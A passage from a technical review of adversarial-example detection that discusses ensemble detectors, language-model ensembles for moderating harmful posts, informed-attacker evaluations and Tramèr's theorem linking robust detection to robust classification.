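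In the fourth row, two of the scores are above 0.95, but LID is far below chance and ENAD drops to 0.603. LID detects FGSM almost perfectly on this network, so the regression probably gave it a large weight, which made ENAD worse at detecting BIM. ENAD had the best AUROC in only seven of the 18 tests on unfamiliar attacks, while the one-class score alone was best in nine.

Craighero and colleagues note that choosing the weights may be difficult or impossible when the attack is unknown, and suggest averaging or voting instead. MDRE's learned weights have the same weakness in principle.

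### Ensembles of language models since 2025

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines five language models to find hate speech, rumours and extremist posts that users have reworded to get past moderation. "Detection" in the title means detecting harmful content. Like Nguyen and Luu's defence, the system tries to label altered text correctly instead of flagging it as altered.

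1. A LLaMA language model rephrases the post several times without changing its meaning.
2. Five classifiers, based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, each estimate the probability that each version is harmful.
3. The system averages all these probabilities. It starts by giving less weight to classifiers whose answers vary between versions and to versions on which the classifiers disagree, and a small neural network then refines the weights.
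4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system labels the post harmful.

In a first experiment, Chai and colleagues used a plain average without learned weights. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on a collection of 6,425 rumour and non-rumour tweets about news events.

| Attack | BERT alone | BERT with rephrasing | Five models with rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 56.9% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
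| TF-adj (synonyms) | 58.3% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| TREPAT (rephrasing by a language model) | 43.6% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| ExplainDrive (changes at several levels) | 75.0% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

Rephrasing accounts for most of the improvement, reducing the average success rate from 58.4% to 21.9%. Adding four more models reduces it further to 15.5%. The extra models help least against TF-adj, where the gain is about one percentage point.

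The ensemble mattered more in the full system, which also trained on altered posts. Against attacks of the kinds used in training, it classified 85.6% of posts correctly, compared with 78.9% for the best version with a single model. Against ExplainDrive, which it had not trained on, the accuracies were 82.9% and 69.2%. Using fixed weights instead of learned ones lowered accuracy by only about one point in both cases. These gains from the ensemble are much larger than MDRE's, but correcting labels is a different task from flagging altered text. Chai and colleagues also tried flagging altered posts and found it less effective.

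They say they assume attackers know the detector, but they used existing general-purpose attacks, and in the second experiment they appear to have tested every defence on the same altered posts. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who designs posts specifically to fool it.

Chai and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the averaged answer is correct. If there are K predictions, each with variance σ², and their expected average lies a distance δ from the threshold, the limit is

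1 − σ² / (Kδ²).

With a standard deviation σ of 0.3, a distance of 0.2 and K = 25 predictions, the formula guarantees a correct answer at least 91% of the time. But it treats the predictions' errors as uncorrelated. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) instead of σ²/K. By this reference's calculation, a correlation of 0.1 lowers the guarantee to 69%, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves no guarantee. Some correlation is likely, because the classifiers learn from the same posts and one language model writes all the rephrasings.

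It is less clear how often one altered text fools several models. Jin and colleagues took texts that TextFooler had altered to fool one network and tested them on two others, which classified 84.9% and 90.2% of them correctly. Most of the texts therefore failed to fool a second network, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' results for word-level attacks on IMDB. Chai and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues' test but mistakenly report these percentages as the rates at which the texts fooled the other networks.

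Models of the same type may still share weaknesses. *EnsemJudge* (2026) describes an ensemble for a related task, detecting Chinese text written by language models, and reports that detectors of the same type respond to attacks in similar ways. The most effective attack was mixing human and machine writing. It reduced two detectors based on RoBERTa to F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.47, while two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, scored 0.66 and 0.91. Here, replacing one of the RoBERTa detectors with a different type of model should help more than adding a third RoBERTa detector.

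### Attackers who know the detector

In the example with three independent detectors, only 0.8% of adversarial texts escape all three. This protects well against attackers who pick their texts at random, but an attacker who knows the detectors can search for the texts that escape, and needs to find only one.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten detectors for adversarial images. Attackers who knew about the detectors could defeat them, and many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them. LID appeared after this survey, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2018 with Anish Athalye.

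These results weaken the premise that all adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If an attacker can find misclassified images that a detector scores as normal, then the detector's measure of abnormality describes the products of particular attacks rather than adversarial examples in general. The images may still be off the manifold in some way the detector doesn't measure, but a defender can't use that difference to detect them.

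In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They tested two ensembles whose parts were meant to cover each other's weaknesses, and a third that joined three independently developed detectors. Informed attackers defeated all three ensembles with small changes to the images. Fooling the three joined detectors took hardly more change than fooling the strongest of them alone.

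He and colleagues also found that adversarial images made to evade one detector often evaded others, and suggest this is one reason combining them helps so little. The detectors had different designs, so varying the design doesn't guarantee different errors. Craighero and colleagues expected ENAD's mix of scores to be hard to fool all at once, but did not test this.

Supporters of ensembles can reply that He and colleagues combined too few defences. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three are unlikely to work against every attack, but that many diverse ones can complement each other. It trains each classifier on images altered in a different way and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Adding members helps if their errors differ enough, but in the half-shared example, no number of members could remove the shared half of the errors.

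Attackers can change text less freely than images, so these experiments don't show that text detectors would fail as easily. A mathematical result about the limits of detection applies more widely.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The difference in difficulty between noticing that a text is suspicious and working out its correct label is smaller than it seems. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector that withstands all changes up to a given size can use it to build a classifier that withstands all changes up to half that size, though the classifier may be extremely slow.

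For text, we can measure the distance between two versions by the number of positions at which their words differ. Suppose the vocabulary is divided into fixed groups of interchangeable words, with "film" and "movie" in the same group, and attackers may only replace a word with another from its group. Every rewording then has the same correct label as the original.

Take a system that either labels a text or rejects it as suspicious. It is robust for an original text x at distance 4 if it labels x correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every version of x with up to four replacements. Tramèr turns such a system into a classifier that never rejects anything:

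1. Run the system on the incoming text. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the text, search all versions within two replacements of it for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that version. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the attacker replaces two words of x to produce x̂. If the system labels x̂ directly, the label is correct, because x̂ is within four replacements of x.

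If the system rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted version, because the system accepts x, which is at most two replacements away. The search might find another version x′ first, but x′ is at most two replacements from x̂ and therefore at most four from x. Since the system is robust at that distance and has accepted x′, its label for x′ must be correct. This proves that the new classifier correctly labels every version of x with up to two replacements.

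Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance 2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance 4, by rejecting any text whose predicted label can be changed by replacing at most two words. If an attacker replaces four words, undoing two of the replacements gives a text that is two replacements from both the original and the altered text. A robust classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so if it labels the altered text incorrectly, the detector rejects the altered text. The detector also rejects normal texts for which the classifier isn't robust, so it can raise many false alarms.

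The search in step 2 can be enormous. By this reference's calculation, a 20-word sentence with nine alternatives for each word has 15,571 versions within two replacements, few enough for a computer to check them all. A 262-word review with as many alternatives per word has about 10³⁴ versions within 13 replacements, or 5% of the words.

### What this implies for claims of easy detection

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. If a detector wrongly flags 20% of normal images and misses 19% of adversarial ones, and the classifier behind it errs on 5% of normal images, the system is robust for at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% of images, provided these rates hold against every attack at the given distance. One published detector had these error rates on CIFAR-10. The best existing classifier was robust for only 10% of images at half that distance, so either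 the detector implied a great advance in classification or its error rates would rise under stronger attacks.

Tramèr examined 14 image detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows four detectors described earlier.

| Detector | Dataset | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best known classifier at half the distance |
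|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |

Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. The implied classifier may need an impossible amount of computation, and nobody has ruled out that robust classification would be easy with unlimited computation. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

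Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem. One such classifier is provably robust for 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a certain distance, and one such detector for 37% at twice that distance. Being able to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the size of the changes that a system can withstand.

We can make the same calculation for RDE, Yoo and colleagues' density detector. It caught 97% of the IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, while falsely flagging 10% of normal reviews. If it did as well against every rewording of the same size, and the classifier misclassified 7% of normal reviews, the theorem would imply that some classifier is robust to rewordings half that size on at least 80% of reviews. In Nguyen and Luu's comparison, no defence kept BERT's accuracy on IMDB above 45% under TextFooler. The comparison is rough because their attacker could replace up to 10% of the words,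 which may be more than half of what TextFooler usually needs. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that RDE would do as well against an informed attacker.

The theorem applies equally to ensembles because it treats the detector as a black box, whether the decision comes from one distance, four language models or a hundred voting classifiers.

Real attacks on text don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Synonym lists rarely form closed groups: "urge" may be listed under "recommend", and "press" under "urge", although "press" can't replace "recommend". Two permitted substitutions can then produce a text that the attacker couldn't have used and that the detector was never meant to handle, so the proof fails. The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that catches 97% of TextFooler's output, but that figure shouldn't be taken as evidence of how well the detector would work against all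 other rewordings.
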